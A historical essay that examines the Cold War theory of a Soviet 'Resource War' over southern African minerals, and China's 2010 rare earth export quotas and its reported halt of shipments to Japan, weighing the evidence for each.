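On 18 September 1980, two years after rebels captured Kolwezi, General Alexander Haig warned a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives about a "resource war". Haig had commanded NATO's forces in Europe until 1979 and would soon become Ronald Reagan's secretary of state. Rear Admiral Robert Hanks gave a geopolitical assessment at the same hearing, and together they described a Soviet Union about to lose its self-sufficiency in raw materials, according to the House Subcommittee on Mines and Mining's *Nonfuel Minerals Policy Review* (1980).

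The strongest version of the theory was that Moscow planned to cut the West off from the cobalt, chromium, manganese and platinum of central and southern Africa, much as Arab governments had embargoed oil in 1973. Such a plan could work only if five things were true: the West depended on a few sources, Moscow wanted to close them, Moscow controlled the governments that owned the mines, those governments accepted the loss of their export income, and Western industry could not adapt in time. The West did depend on a few sources, but the evidence for the other four conditions is much weaker, and some of the most quoted evidence is probably false.

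### Who spread the idea

Representative Jim Santini of Nevada, a mining state, chaired the House Subcommittee on Mines and Mining. Its members toured Zaire, South Africa and Zimbabwe in January 1980, and the subcommittee published its findings that July. The United States imported more than half of its supply of 24 of 32 essential minerals, a vulnerability that the subcommittee considered "more serious than the energy crisis". It noted that people increasingly called southern Africa "the Persian Gulf of minerals".

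The volume *The Resource War in 3-D: Dependency, Diplomacy, Defense* came out of a Pittsburgh conference the same year. Ten days before Haig testified, one of its editors, Daniel Fine of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote in Business Week about Moscow's "ominous shift" towards buying minerals. In *L'Union soviétique et les minerais stratégiques*, Rezun (1987) weighs the case for and against the theory. He notes that Reagan used it in his 1980 campaign speeches, and names the Committee on the Present Danger, a hawkish American pressure group, among its promoters.

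The theory suited South Africa's government because it made a country under growing pressure over apartheid look like an indispensable ally. In one of its posters, which Shafer received in the mail, the government told Americans that "ready or not, we are in a resource war" and that they should "stop treating South Africa as a moral leper". The embassy also sent him weekly pamphlets, including one titled "South Africa: Persian Gulf of Minerals".

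American mining companies wanted lower taxes and permission to explore federal land, and Rezun thinks the theory suited them too. These interests help explain why the theory spread so widely before anyone had produced good evidence for it, though they don't make it false.

Advocates of the "Resource War" claim disagreed about whether the Soviet Union was rich or poor in minerals. Daniel Mariaschin of the Anti-Defamation League wrote in the Los Angeles Times in February 1981 that the country was self-sufficient in 21 essential metals and minerals and nearly so in six more. Haig, Hanks and Fine thought it was running short. (Mariaschin's article is in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library, in a folder titled *Strategic Minerals -USSR* from the files of Jack Matlock, a Soviet specialist in Reagan's White House.)

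The two views imply different dangers. A self-sufficient Soviet Union could block African exports without hurting its own factories, whereas one short of metal would want the ore for itself. The political scientist David Haglund drew this distinction in a 1983 working paper that Rezun cites. Some alarmists, he wrote, believed Moscow wanted to cripple Western industry. Others thought it needed the minerals, lacked the foreign currency to buy them and would therefore seize them.

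### The "two great treasure houses"

The most famous evidence of Soviet intentions is a remark attributed to Leonid Brezhnev, that the Soviet aim was to "gain control of the two great treasure houses on which the West depends", meaning the oil of the Persian Gulf and the minerals of central and southern Africa. Fisher (1986), in *Moscow's Strategy in Southern Africa*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, treats the remark as an admission of policy.

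Fisher's footnote leads to page 23 of *The Real War*, a 1980 book by former President Richard Nixon. No later version clearly leads to an earlier source. Rezun dates the remark to 1973, adds the word "apparently" and cites a 1983 article by William Severin. In another version, which American conservatives circulated in the early 1980s, Brezhnev speaks to Warsaw Pact leaders in Prague in 1973.

A published collection of Brezhnev's speeches lists two that he gave in Prague on 23 February that year, one on receiving a Czechoslovak decoration and the other at a rally for the twenty-fifth anniversary of the communist takeover. Both were public ceremonies, not meetings of Warsaw Pact leaders. He could still have said something in private, but the Prague version and Fisher's use exactly the same English words, which suggests a common English source rather than two independent reports. None of the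 versions includes a transcript or a Russian text.

The remark is therefore hearsay. Even if Brezhnev made it, a wish to gain control of minerals does not amount to a plan to stop selling them.

Other quotations have similar problems. Nikita Khrushchev is supposed to have said in 1960 that the Soviet Union should use its influence over mineral-rich countries to hold the West hostage. Rezun's source is a 1981 position paper from the American Die Casting Institute, a trade association. American writers also quoted a Soviet major general, A. N. Lagovskiy, who called dependence on imported minerals the "weak link" in American military power. Lagovskiy was describing a weakness, as many American generals also did.

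Rezun did find Soviet specialists writing about southern African minerals. A. A. Arbatov and a co-author expected a black majority government in South Africa to restrict foreign companies sharply, and thought it might then align its policy on chromium, manganese, platinum and gold with that of other developing countries. But they were forecasting what South Africans would do, and their forecast suggests a producers' cartel more than a refusal to sell. According to Rezun, minerals experts at the CIA and the National Security Council conceded that they had no evidence of a Soviet master plan.

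The "Resource War" was a Western theory about Soviet aims. Its advocates inferred the plan from Soviet arms deliveries, trade figures and second-hand quotations, and never produced a Soviet document that set it out. Soviet secrecy made these inferences hard to check. In 1977 Moscow banned the publication of figures on its foreign trade in non-ferrous metals, so Western governments had to estimate them.

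A story about the Soviet Union in Africa could be repeated often and still be false. *The USSR and Southern Africa during the Cold War* (Shubin, 2008) gives the example of "General Konstantin Shaganovitch", supposedly a chemical warfare expert who commanded Soviet forces in Angola. He did not exist, and his name combined those of two real generals, Vassily Shakhnovich and Konstantin Kurochkin. The story spread from a British journalist's book to academic works and eventually to a submission by former South African commanders to their country's Truth and Reconciliation Commission.

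### How dependent was the West?

The theory was strongest on this point. The next table, from a State Department report in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library, shows shares of world output and reserves in 1979. Some of the Soviet figures include other communist countries.

| Metal | Central and southern Africa, share of output | Soviet Union, share of output | Both together, share of reserves |
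|---|---|---|---|
| Platinum group | 48% | 48% | 99% |
| Vanadium | 42% | 28% | 95% |
| Manganese ore | 21% | 46% | 87% |
| Cobalt | 54% | 11% | 74% |
| Chromium ore | 39% | 25% | 98% |

The United States imported 90 per cent of its chromium, 98 per cent of its manganese and all its cobalt. Western Europe and Japan depended on imports about as heavily. If Moscow had controlled the African mines, it would have had a near monopoly on platinum and about two-thirds of the world's output of cobalt, manganese and chromium.

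The reserve figures are less alarming than they look. Reserves include only the ore that companies can profitably mine at current prices with current methods, so they grow when prices rise or methods improve. Shafer points out that the world's chromite reserves had increased by 675 per cent in thirty years, and manganese reserves by more than 1,100 per cent, despite continued mining. South African ore was so rich and cheap that companies had little reason to look for deposits elsewhere.

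The theory also treated central and southern Africa as a single supplier without proving that it was one. Zaire, Zambia, Zimbabwe and South Africa had separate governments, several of them hostile to one another. But much of the region's metal reached the sea by South African railways and ports, a shared weakness that Shafer thought tied the region's production together more than anything else. He wanted the United States to help pay for other routes.

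Claims about the sea route were less reliable. Fisher wrote that 25,000 ships a year rounded the Cape of Good Hope, and an American admiral told a 1981 conference it was 26,000. The South African navy, which had no reason to play down the route's importance, counted 6,500.

### What the Soviet Union was buying and selling

Seven months after the hearing, Haig was running the State Department, and its Bureau of Intelligence and Research partly agreed with him. In a report of 16 April 1981, also in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library, the bureau accepted that the Soviet Union was becoming less self-sufficient but doubted that any shortfall in the next several years would be large enough to start an international scramble for minerals.

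The bureau gave mostly geological and economic reasons. The best ores west of the Urals were running out, and those in Siberia were far from factories and expensive to mine. Soviet mining technology lagged behind the West's, workers kept leaving the remote mines, and the armed forces and the energy industry had priority for investment. East European countries, which had once obtained nearly all their imported raw materials from Moscow, were starting to buy elsewhere.

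Moscow was also earning more foreign currency from oil, gas, gold and platinum, so it could keep other minerals for its own industry. Western demand for Soviet chromium had fallen because the steelmakers had switched to South African ore.

The State Department's figures for Soviet exports show how mixed the picture was.

| Soviet exports | 1975 | 1979 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanadium slag (tonnes) | 20,600 | 12,000 | −42% |
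| Chromium ore (thousand tonnes) | 1,170 | 750 | −36% |
| Manganese ore (thousand tonnes) | 1,410 | 1,250 | −11% |
| Platinum group (thousand troy ounces) | 1,361 | 2,145 | +58% |
| Nickel (thousand tonnes) | 13 | 26 | +100% |

(The main text of the report lists nickel among the metals whose exports fell, by 17 per cent. Its own tables contradict this.)

Fine and other advocates stressed the falling exports. Chromium seems to fit their case best, but the Soviet Union mined 15 per cent more of it in 1979 than in 1975. Subtracting exports from output leaves about 910,000 tonnes at home in 1975 and 1,650,000 in 1979, an increase of roughly 80 per cent. The Soviet Union could use this ore itself, though these rough estimates cannot show how much went into furnaces and how much into a military reserve.

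Platinum is the better test of whether Moscow meant to deny minerals to the West. The Soviet Union and southern Africa together produced 96 per cent of the world's supply, so platinum was one of the best metals Moscow could have chosen to withhold. Instead, the Soviet Union sold over 50 per cent more of it in 1979 than in 1975.

Rezun concludes that Moscow behaved like an aggressive trader in search of hard currency. He describes tacit cooperation with South African companies over platinum prices, and collusion over diamonds, while Moscow was supporting the movements fighting South Africa's government. In nickel, Moscow undercut its competitors instead. The open-market price in November 1982 was $1.90 a pound, compared with the main producers' list price of $3.20, and Rezun blames Soviet dumping for much of Canada's loss of market share. Supporting prices and undercutting them are both ways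 to make money, and neither deprives the West of metal.

Other evidence also suggests that the Soviet Union was becoming a more ordinary customer. It had long-term contracts for bauxite from Guinea, tin from Bolivia and phosphates from Morocco, often in exchange for technical help. A NATO committee found in July 1980 that such agreements had only a marginal effect on world markets. The committee expected Soviet dependence on imported cobalt to shrink by 1985, and the State Department thought an expansion of the Norilsk mines in Siberia might leave some cobalt for export.

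State Department analysts warned that Moscow might still complicate Western access to minerals whenever it could, especially in Zaire, Zambia, Zimbabwe and South Africa. Hans Landsberg, an economist at Resources for the Future, took a similar view in Resources. He thought a Soviet "grand design" extremely unlikely but expected Moscow to exploit any trouble that arose. Such opportunism could worsen a crisis, but only after someone else had started it.

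### Did Moscow buy cobalt before the invasion?

Many saw the invasion of Shaba as a rehearsal for the Resource War. Mariaschin wrote that the province had been an objective of Moscow's "surrogates" for nearly two decades. The accusation combined three claims: that the Soviet Union had bought up cobalt in advance, that Cuba had trained the rebels, and that Moscow or Havana had ordered the attack.

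Rezun criticizes the theory but repeats the story of Soviet buying without giving a source. In his version, the Soviet Union foresaw the unrest, which it may or may not have stirred up, and bought two years' supply of cobalt on the London Metal Exchange. The price then rose sevenfold, which helped persuade France to send troops.

Several details are wrong. The London Metal Exchange did not trade cobalt until 2010. Elsewhere in his article, Rezun says the price rose sevenfold in a fortnight, but the spot price rose less than sixfold, over seven months. French paratroopers landed in May 1978, long before most of that increase.

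The claimed quantity, two years' supply, is also hard to believe. Soviet refineries produced about 3,900 tonnes of cobalt in 1977, by American estimates, and the country imported roughly 500 tonnes of metal. Two years' supply would have been about 8,800 tonnes, more than a third of the world's annual output. A purchase of that size ought to have raised the spot price sharply, yet just before the crisis the spot price was only about a sixth above Zaire's contract price. If "two years' supply" meant two years of imports, including concentrates, the figure falls to 3,000 tonnes, which would still have been very noticeable in so small a market.

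The CIA estimated that Soviet cobalt imports hardly changed in the 1970s, but this is only weak evidence against the story. The State Department's table gives the same round numbers every year, 1,000 tonnes in concentrates and 500 tonnes of metal, so the figures are plainly guesses. They also omit the 2,000 tonnes that Zaire sold to the Soviet Union in 1979, so American intelligence could also have missed a moderate purchase in early 1978.

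Even if the purchase took place, it would prove little, because any buyer who followed the news had good reason to stock up. Rebels had already invaded the same province in 1977, and Zaire was about to ration supplies to its customers.

### Did Moscow or Havana direct it?

The claim about Cuban training is better supported. In a report of 28 May 1978, the CIA concluded that the Katangan exiles had not been a serious threat until Cuban advisers reorganised and re-equipped them in 1975. The report also listed Angolan towns where the CIA believed the Cubans had set up training bases.

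The exiles had allied with the MPLA, which was about to take power in Angola. In November 1975, some 200 of them fought beside its troops and a smaller group of Cubans to defend the approaches to the capital, Luanda. Mobutu was backing the MPLA's main rival. Cuba and Angola therefore had a good reason, unrelated to cobalt, to arm Mobutu's enemies.

The evidence supports Cuban help for the rebels before 1978, but it does not establish that Angola or Cuba ordered the attack on Kolwezi. Cuba denied any part in it, and the rebels had their own reasons for returning to the province they had left in the 1960s. A government that trains a force for one war can later lose control of it. The evidence leaves open what Angola and Cuba knew about the invasion, and there is no sign that anyone planned it to deprive the West of cobalt.

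### Could Moscow control the producers?

Fisher's best evidence is Soviet arms sales. By his figures, the Soviet Union sold Mozambique $978 million worth of arms between 1975 and 1983, more than three-quarters of the country's arms imports. It had sold Angola about $4 billion worth since 1975, and 35,000 Cuban troops were helping to keep the government there in power. Shubin cites Russian records of 3.7 billion roubles' worth of military supplies to Angola from 1976 to early 1989, which is on a similar scale.

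Fisher's own account shows that Angola's dependence on foreign soldiers gave the countries that sent them only limited influence over its government. Angola signed an agreement with South Africa in early 1984 over Soviet objections, and its president then stayed away from the funeral of the Soviet leader Yuri Andropov. In Zimbabwe, the source of the high-grade chromium that had caused trouble in the 1960s, Moscow had backed Joshua Nkomo. His rival Robert Mugabe, whom China supported, won power in 1980, and relations with Moscow were strained for several years.

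Zambia, a large cobalt producer, is a more direct test. It bought almost 70 per cent of its imported arms from the Soviet Union between 1979 and 1983. During those years it charged Western customers as much as it could for its cobalt, but it kept selling to them.

Shubin, who draws partly on his own experience of Soviet dealings with Africa, argues that Moscow supported the liberation movements because it thought their cause just and because it was competing with the United States. He does not list minerals among its motives. In 1961, he writes, leaders of the South African Communist Party asked for a Soviet opinion on armed struggle after they and Nelson Mandela's group had already decided on it. The Soviet official Boris Ponomarev replied, "You know better." Shubin is sympathetic to the Soviet side, and the records would not show a motive that officials did not write down. Still, his examples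 and Fisher's both support the main point that these movements and governments made many decisions for themselves.

Landsberg and Price, writing in Resources, considered how Moscow might have denied minerals to the West. They thought Moscow had too little foreign currency to outbid Western buyers and was unlikely to send large numbers of its own troops so far. Backing local rebels was cheaper, but newly independent governments would not give up their independence to another foreign power.

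Their point about money is weaker for cobalt than for the other metals, because the cobalt market was small. Zaire's whole output for 1979 was worth about $830 million at the contract price. The Soviet Union spent $4.5 billion on imported steel that year. It could have afforded to corner cobalt for a while, though its own purchases would have raised the price, and it would have had to buy more every year to keep the West short.

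### Who would give up the income?

Even allies that obeyed Moscow would have had to give up dollar income to deny the West their minerals. Santini's subcommittee thought this might happen, warning that developing countries were renegotiating contracts and that an "anti-West, anti-industrial bias" could lead them to behave erratically. That was a fair warning about the risks to Western mining companies, many of which had already lost mines to nationalisation. But governments usually nationalise mines to keep more of the export revenue.

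By 1983 Angola and Mozambique were both looking for Western investors, although their Marxist governments, treaties with Moscow and Soviet-armed militaries made them the obvious candidates to join a Soviet-inspired embargo. Shafer called their search for investors a "rather pathetic spectacle" and doubted that Moscow would find many governments in the region willing to give up mineral sales to the West for its sake. Fisher, on the other side of the argument, complained that Mozambique still took Moscow's side on every important issue, but he too described it as "eager for Western economic aid".

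Landsberg and Price found the same pattern in Guinea and Zimbabwe, where new left-wing governments tried to increase their mineral exports to the West. Rezun knew of no pro-Soviet country in the region that had refused to trade with Western ones. They needed Western currency for goods that the Soviet Union could not supply. (Bohdan Szuprowicz, one of the theory's most vocal advocates, cited Angola as a member of Comecon, the Soviet trading bloc, which bartered its minerals for Soviet goods. But Angola is missing from the State Department's list of the bloc's members.)

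In Hirschman's terms, the pattern of dependence worked against an embargo, because the mining countries needed their Western customers more urgently than those customers needed any one of them. Moscow could have reversed this only by buying the metal itself or paying the producers not to sell. It was poorly placed to do either because it relied on its own raw material exports to pay for American grain.

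War and civil unrest could halt exports even though every government in the region wanted them to continue. Landsberg regarded prolonged turmoil in South Africa as the main danger. Shafer added that South African attacks on Angola and Mozambique were likely to give Moscow more openings, so drawing closer to South Africa to protect the mineral supply could make it less secure.

### Could the West have adapted in time?

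The most frightening estimate came from a West German study, which, according to Shafer, found that losing 30 per cent of the country's chromium imports for a year would cut industrial production by a quarter and put six to eight million people out of work. But the study assumed that nobody would respond to the shortage. The US National Materials Advisory Board estimated that 31 per cent of American chromium use could switch immediately to available substitutes, and 64 per cent within five to ten years. If German industry was at all similar, substitution alone could in principle have covered most of the loss. Factories would still have needed time to obtain substitutes and adjust their machines, so some damage was likely.

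The Congressional Research Service examined a possible loss of South African mineral supplies for Senator George McGovern's subcommittee on Africa. According to Ridgeway's *Pretoria's Stranglehold?* (1980), it concluded that these supplies were "significant but not critical" to the United States and other industrial countries. American users could manage for three to five years with stockpiles, lower consumption and new technology. The more immediate harm would come indirectly, from inflation and lost production in Europe and Japan, which had smaller stockpiles.

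The researchers worried more about the fifth to tenth years than the first, which was unusual because users normally adapt better with time. But stockpiles run out, and if steelmakers had not found other ore or changed their methods by then, stainless steel could have become scarce.

Shafer listed the American stockpile in 1983 as holding enough chromium for 26 months of consumption, enough manganese for 39 months and enough platinum for 10. He thought the threat to weapons production was especially exaggerated. Many war plans assumed that munitions would run out within a month of all-out fighting, and some parts for replacements took 18 months or longer to make. In a short war, factory capacity would therefore have limited production well before a shortage of metal did.

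He was too optimistic about new mines. He expected that a sustained price rise would lead domestic mines to supply 20 to 30 per cent of the United States' cobalt within one or two years, but the Congressional Budget Office estimated that opening a mine would take three or four. The cobalt shock had shown that users other than engine makers could cut their cobalt use substantially within a few years, but not how they would cope if supply stopped completely.

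European governments and Japan had the most reason to be afraid, because they imported more and had stockpiled less. Landsberg observed that they mostly did not believe in the Resource War, perhaps because they knew the Soviet Union better as a trading partner, or because they had long been used to depending on imports.

### The stockpile, 1981–1985

The theory reached the White House with Reagan, whose administration bought 5.2 million pounds of cobalt for the stockpile in 1981 for $78 million. The purchase closed only about an eighth of the gap between the stockpile and its goal of 85.4 million pounds, a modest response to a supposed Soviet campaign against Western industry. That goal dated from the Ford administration, before either invasion of Shaba, so the purchase is weak evidence that the theory drove policy.

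Congress passed laws on materials policy in 1980 and 1984, and Rezun links both to the fear of losing foreign supplies. Landsberg wrote that every decade or so politicians passed a law calling for a sound minerals industry, but little followed because such laws came without money or specific instructions. He preferred a better stockpile, noting that a year's supply of cobalt for the United States cost about as much as two days of imported oil.

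In July 1985 the administration proposed to cut the stockpile goals for cobalt and chromium by at least 75 per cent, halve the goal for manganese and eliminate the one for platinum. The new cobalt goal would have been at most 21.4 million pounds. In 1982 the government had held about 42 million pounds, half the old goal but twice the proposed one. Changing the goal alone would therefore have turned a serious shortage into a surplus of more than a year's American consumption.

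Landsberg and Price saw the proposal as a sign that the administration was relaxed about depending on South Africa, and they gave it extra weight because nobody could accuse Reagan of neglecting national security. Their inference is reasonable, but there are other possible explanations. Planners may have changed their assumption about the length of a war, as in 1973 and 1976. A lower goal would also have let the Treasury sell metal instead of buying more. Whatever the motive, an administration that expected Moscow to cut off Africa's cobalt would hardly have chosen to hold so much less of it.

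Congress had not yet acted on the proposal when Landsberg and Price wrote. If it had agreed, the cobalt the government bought in 1981 would have become part of a surplus four years later.

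## China's rare earth quotas and the 2010 dispute with Japan

People who warned of a Resource War feared that a hostile power would gain control of nearly all the world's supply of an important metal. By 2010 China controlled nearly all the world's supply of rare earths, mainly because it produced them more cheaply than anyone else. Later accounts often merge two events from that year. In July China announced a cut in the amount of rare earths that Chinese companies could export to the whole world. In September, after a Chinese trawler collided with Japanese patrol ships near disputed islands, Japanese companies reported that Chinese ports had stopped shipping rare earths to Japan, which China denied.

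### How China became the main supplier

The 17 rare earths are the 15 lanthanides, scandium and yttrium. They are fairly abundant in the Earth's crust, but they occur mixed together, and separating them takes a long series of chemical steps. The light ones include cerium, used to polish glass, and neodymium, used in the strongest permanent magnets. The heavy ones are scarcer. Magnet makers add two of them, dysprosium and terbium, to magnets that have to work in hot motors.

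In the 1980s the United States dominated rare earth production, largely through the Mountain Pass mine in California. By the early 2000s American output was near zero and China produced over 80,000 tons a year (Vekasi 2018, *Politics, markets, and rare commodities*). Low wages and loose environmental rules kept Chinese costs down. China's biggest rare earth mine also produces iron ore, which helps cover its fixed costs (Gholz and Hughes 2021, *Review of International Political Economy*). In southern China, small operators could leach heavy rare earths out of shallow clay with little equipment.

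The Chinese government encouraged rare earth exports and later discouraged them. It began refunding value-added tax on them in 1985, according to *Critical Mineral Export Restrictions*, an article by Wang, Cook and Teixeira, analysts at the Breakthrough Institute, an American environmental think tank. As Chinese factories came to need more of the metals, the government ended the refunds in 2005 and taxed exports from 2007. It also tightened its export quotas year by year.

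### The quota cut of July 2010

The quota for 2010 was just over 30,000 tonnes, 40 per cent less than in 2009, according to the French research institute Ifri. Most of the cut came in July, when China announced a 72 per cent reduction in the allowance for the second half of the year. The announcement immediately alarmed Japan's trade ministry. *15 Years After the Senkaku Collision, Japan Faces Another Rare Earth 'Nightmare'* (Seo, 2026) describes the ministry's director for non-ferrous metals rushing into a superior's office with the news, two months before the collision.

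China's smaller export quota for 2010 did not necessarily mean smaller exports. Erickson (2019) cites estimates by the investment firm Dacha Capital that exporters used only 53 per cent of their quota in 2009 and would use 93 per cent after the cut. On those estimates, legal exports would rise slightly, from about 26,500 tonnes (assuming a 2009 quota of about 50,000 tonnes) to about 28,000. The cut removed most of the unused quota just as demand was recovering from a recession, so any further disruption would cause a shortage, as it had for cobalt in 1978.

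Beijing said the quotas were meant to protect the environment, but Vekasi finds more evidence that they were meant to help Chinese manufacturers. An export quota raises prices abroad and leaves more metal at home, which gives foreign companies a reason to move their factories to China. Some Japanese companies did so. China was withholding supply, but it was not demanding that any foreign government change its policy.

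### Did China order a stop to shipments?

The collision happened on 7 September near the islands that Japan calls the Senkaku and China the Diaoyu. Japan sent the trawler's crew home but held the captain, Zhan Qixiong, and on 19 September it extended his detention. Two days later traders reported that Chinese customs had stopped clearing rare earths for Japan.

The best evidence for a deliberate halt to exports is a survey by Japan's trade ministry. The ministry wrote to 152 companies and got 66 replies, 31 of them from companies that traded in rare earths. All 31 reported trouble. According to Vekasi, 45 per cent said that goods had been held up in the customs area at the port, and 35 per cent said that customs had refused their export licences. The agreement among all 31 traders is hard to dismiss, although companies with problems may have been more likely to reply and the ministry had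 a grievance to document.

The quota does not explain the timing well. Wang and colleagues cite industry observers who expected it to last until at least late October. They also quote a press report in which an executive at a rare earth manufacturer in China said customs officials had told him to "stop exports until the 29th". *China denies rare earth ban on Japan* (2010) gives the same date as the deadline for Japanese prosecutors to decide whether to charge the captain. If the executive's account is accurate, the match is unlikely to be a coincidence.

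China's premier denied that the country had obstructed the trade. The commerce minister suggested that Chinese companies might have paused shipments out of patriotism. But in late 2012 an article in the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, said more or less openly that China had halted exports to Japan.

*Did China really ban rare earth metals exports to Japan?* notes that the reported halt in exports to Japan has become a standard example of Chinese economic coercion, but questions whether it happened. The political scientist Iain Johnston raises the most detailed doubts in *How New and Assertive Is China's New Assertiveness?* (2013), which examines Japanese customs data for six categories of rare earths at four ports, or 24 series in all. A central order should have reduced imports in all 24 series together, but imports rose in 46 per cent of them in September, 17 per cent in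 October and 41 per cent in November. Johnston concluded that if there was an embargo, it was "a very ragged one".

We can learn little from the September figure because ships took three to five days to reach Japan, so a stop on 21 September could have affected only about the last week of that month's arrivals. October is a better test, and only four of the 24 series rose that month. This looks like a broad decline with some exceptions, although exporters running out of quota could have caused part of it.

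Gholz and Hughes reply to Johnston that, because the trade was so small, smuggling part of one small ship's cargo out of China could have met much of Japan's normal demand. This is plausible, but Japanese customs might not have recorded smuggled goods as Chinese. More helpfully, a Japanese newspaper reporter who covered the industry told them in an interview that there had clearly been a central order, and that Chinese customs houses often carried out such orders unevenly.

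Chinese officials probably ordered an informal hold on shipments to Japan, with patchy results. It is unclear how senior these officials were, because most of the evidence comes from Japanese officials and companies, who could see what happened at the ports but not who ordered it.

### Did the stop free the captain?

Japan announced the captain's release on 24 September, three days after Chinese rare earth shipments reportedly stopped. Japanese companies were thought to hold enough rare earths for several months, so a shortage could not have done much damage by then, and the stop could have influenced the decision only as a threat.

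The threat was frightening. Tatsuya Terazawa, then in charge of economic policy at the trade ministry, recalled a colleague's warning that the car industry's entire supply chain could halt. He admitted having "zero knowledge about rare earths", according to *How Japan built a rare-earth supply chain without China* (Davis, 2025). But the ministry was only beginning to understand the problem, and newspapers first reported the export stoppage the day before the captain's release.

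China had also put pressure on Japan by cancelling government meetings, detaining four Japanese citizens for allegedly photographing military sites, and escalating its demands for the captain's return from its embassy to the premier. Any of these might have persuaded Japan to release him without the halt in rare earth exports. The halt may have added to the pressure, but there is no good evidence that it was decisive.

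The timing of the recovery also makes the stop look like a poor bargaining tool. Gholz and Hughes write that China ended the embargo when the captain returned, but Japan's trade minister complained on 12 October that the situation had "not at all returned to normal", according to *Japanese minister says China rare earth de facto export ban persists* (2010). According to a timeline by NATO StratCom COE, a research centre on strategic communications, Chinese customs also held up shipments to Europe and the United States for ten days in October, and trade with Japan was fully restored only on 29 November. China had already got its concession and had little to gain from two more months of disruption. The delays may have come from the shrinking quota, slow officials or continued anger at Japan.

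On the larger question of who owned the islands, China gained nothing. In 2012 the Japanese government effectively nationalised them.

### The price peak and the ways around the quota

Rare earth prices peaked in the summer of 2011, more than six months after shipments to Japan had resumed. Cerium rose 36-fold, from $4.15 a kilogram in January 2010 to $150.55, according to Human Progress, a project of the libertarian Cato Institute. That was a far greater increase than cobalt's in 1978. With a price elasticity of 0.1, a shortfall of about 30 per cent would produce such a rise.

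The September stoppage could have caused a peak so much later only by frightening buyers. The quota was probably the main cause. Because it limited tonnage, exporters had good reason to fill it with expensive metals rather than cheap ones such as cerium. Buyers then made the shortage worse. Gholz and Hughes describe a Japanese company, Santoku, that had stored a year's supply of waste from magnet grinding, which it could recycle into new magnets. During the crisis, its customers asked it to build the store up to two years' supply instead of using it.

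Exporters had two main ways around the quota. The legal way was to mix a rare earth with a little of another metal and export the result freely, because the quota did not cover some lightly processed alloys, as Gholz explained in a 2014 study for the Council on Foreign Relations. The other was smuggling, especially through Vietnam. A frequently repeated estimate puts smuggling at 15 to 30 per cent of Chinese production, though this can only be a guess, since nobody records illegal exports. China mined about 105,000 tonnes in 2011, so smugglers would have moved between 16,000 and 32,000 tonnes, compared with a legal quota of about 30,000.

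Users also cut back on rare earths. Some oil refineries temporarily used other catalysts, according to Human Progress' *China's Rare Earths Aren't as Rare as You Think*. Some makers of high-quality glass polished it with zirconium compounds instead of cerium oxide (Seaman 2012). Magnet makers learned to concentrate dysprosium at the surface of a magnet, where it is most effective, so they needed less of it. Japan's imports of rare earths fell from 28,500 tonnes in 2010 to 6,100 in the first half of 2012, less than half the 2010 rate.

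The Japanese government paid for some of this work through Terazawa's rescue package, which was worth a little over $1 billion. About $513 million of it subsidized 160 projects, including 65 to reduce or replace the use of rare earths, 62 to recycle them and only seven to find new suppliers. Like the cobalt users of the 1980s, many customers never came back. A Japanese industry committee reported in 2014 that demand for some rare earths had not recovered even though supply was back to normal.

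Vekasi tried to separate the effect of the September stop from that of quotas and prices. Her statistical model uses monthly imports from 2005 to 2014 to measure how widely Japan and the United States spread their purchases. Both countries faced the same quotas, but Japan diversified further and sustained it, while the United States partly reversed its diversification after 2012. She concludes that political coercion, more than scarcity, drove Japan's response. The comparison is persuasive, but Japan's much larger magnet industry, which had more to lose, could explain part of the difference. *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains* finds that China's restrictions spurred innovation in the foreign industries that used rare earths, perhaps enough to leave those industries better off.

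Prices had collapsed by 2013, a year before the World Trade Organization ruled against China, so the ruling cannot have caused the fall. China had defended its export duties as environmental protection and its quotas as conservation of a limited resource. A panel rejected both arguments on 26 March 2014, and the Appellate Body upheld its findings on 7 August, according to the US Trade Representative's case summary, *Measures Related to the Exportation of Rare Earths, Tungsten and Molybdenum*. China kept the quotas through 2014 and then dropped them.

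### Did the market solve the problem?

Human Progress concludes that market forces can quickly undermine a supplier's leverage. Gholz and Hughes argue similarly but more carefully. They treat the episode as a best case for economic sanctions and find that Japan still avoided most of the harm. However, the episode was a rather weak test of what a near monopoly can do, because the stoppage lasted about ten weeks, some shipments got through, and the affected companies had months of stock. Gholz and Hughes allow that it may have failed because China never fully committed to it.

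The market also added less new supply than people often suppose. Judging by mine output, China's share of world production fell only from about 95 per cent in 2011 to 86 per cent in 2012. Rare Element Resources, an American exploration company, put output outside China at 13 per cent of the total in 2015, and counting illegal Chinese mining would make the non-Chinese share smaller. The commonly quoted figure of about 70 per cent for China's share by 2014 may reflect what the new mines were expected to produce.

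Those mines were mainly Mountain Pass, which the American company Molycorp had reopened, and Lynas's Mount Weld in Australia. Both needed high prices and got into serious financial trouble when prices fell. Molycorp went bankrupt in 2015, and Mountain Pass closed again. Mount Weld survived because Japan supported Lynas when private investors would probably have given up.

Mining was also easier to replace than processing. According to Human Progress, China still has 61 per cent of rare earth mining but 92 per cent of processing. After 2010, China reorganised its industry by closing illegal mines and merging the rest into six state-owned groups. This made smuggling harder and gave Beijing more control over any later restriction.

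Japan's support for Lynas began in 2011, when the trading company Sojitz and the state minerals agency JOGMEC provided $250 million in loans and equity. In return, Japan was to get about 8,500 tonnes of rare earths a year for ten years, nearly 30 per cent of its demand, according to Eco-Business' *Lynas seals Japan rare earth sales deal*. Lynas ships its ore concentrate to a separation plant in Malaysia, where local opposition to the plant's radioactive waste delayed the start by months. Quartz reports that the Japanese lenders eased the loan's terms in 2016 to keep Lynas from collapsing. In 2019 they revised the loan again in exchange for priority supply until 2038.

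China's share of Japanese rare earth imports fell from 85 per cent in 2009 to 58 per cent in 2020, according to *What lessons can be learned from Japan's critical minerals strategy?* (Solís and Tagami, 2026). This is a bigger gain in security than it appears. With a price elasticity of 1, losing all Chinese supply would have multiplied the price for Japanese buyers by 6.7 in 2009 but by only 2.4 in 2020.

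This gain was limited. In 2024 Japan bought 63 per cent of its rare earth metals from China and another 32 per cent from Vietnam, whose industry is closely tied to China's, according to CSIS's *China's Rare Earth Campaign Against Japan*. These figures cover only metals, so they are not directly comparable with the 58 per cent. Japan also still depended heavily on China for heavy rare earths. Sojitz and JOGMEC invested another A$200 million in Lynas in 2023, partly to develop the separation of dysprosium and terbium. Lynas produced its first separated heavy rare earths in May 2025, a month after China imposed much stricter export controls.

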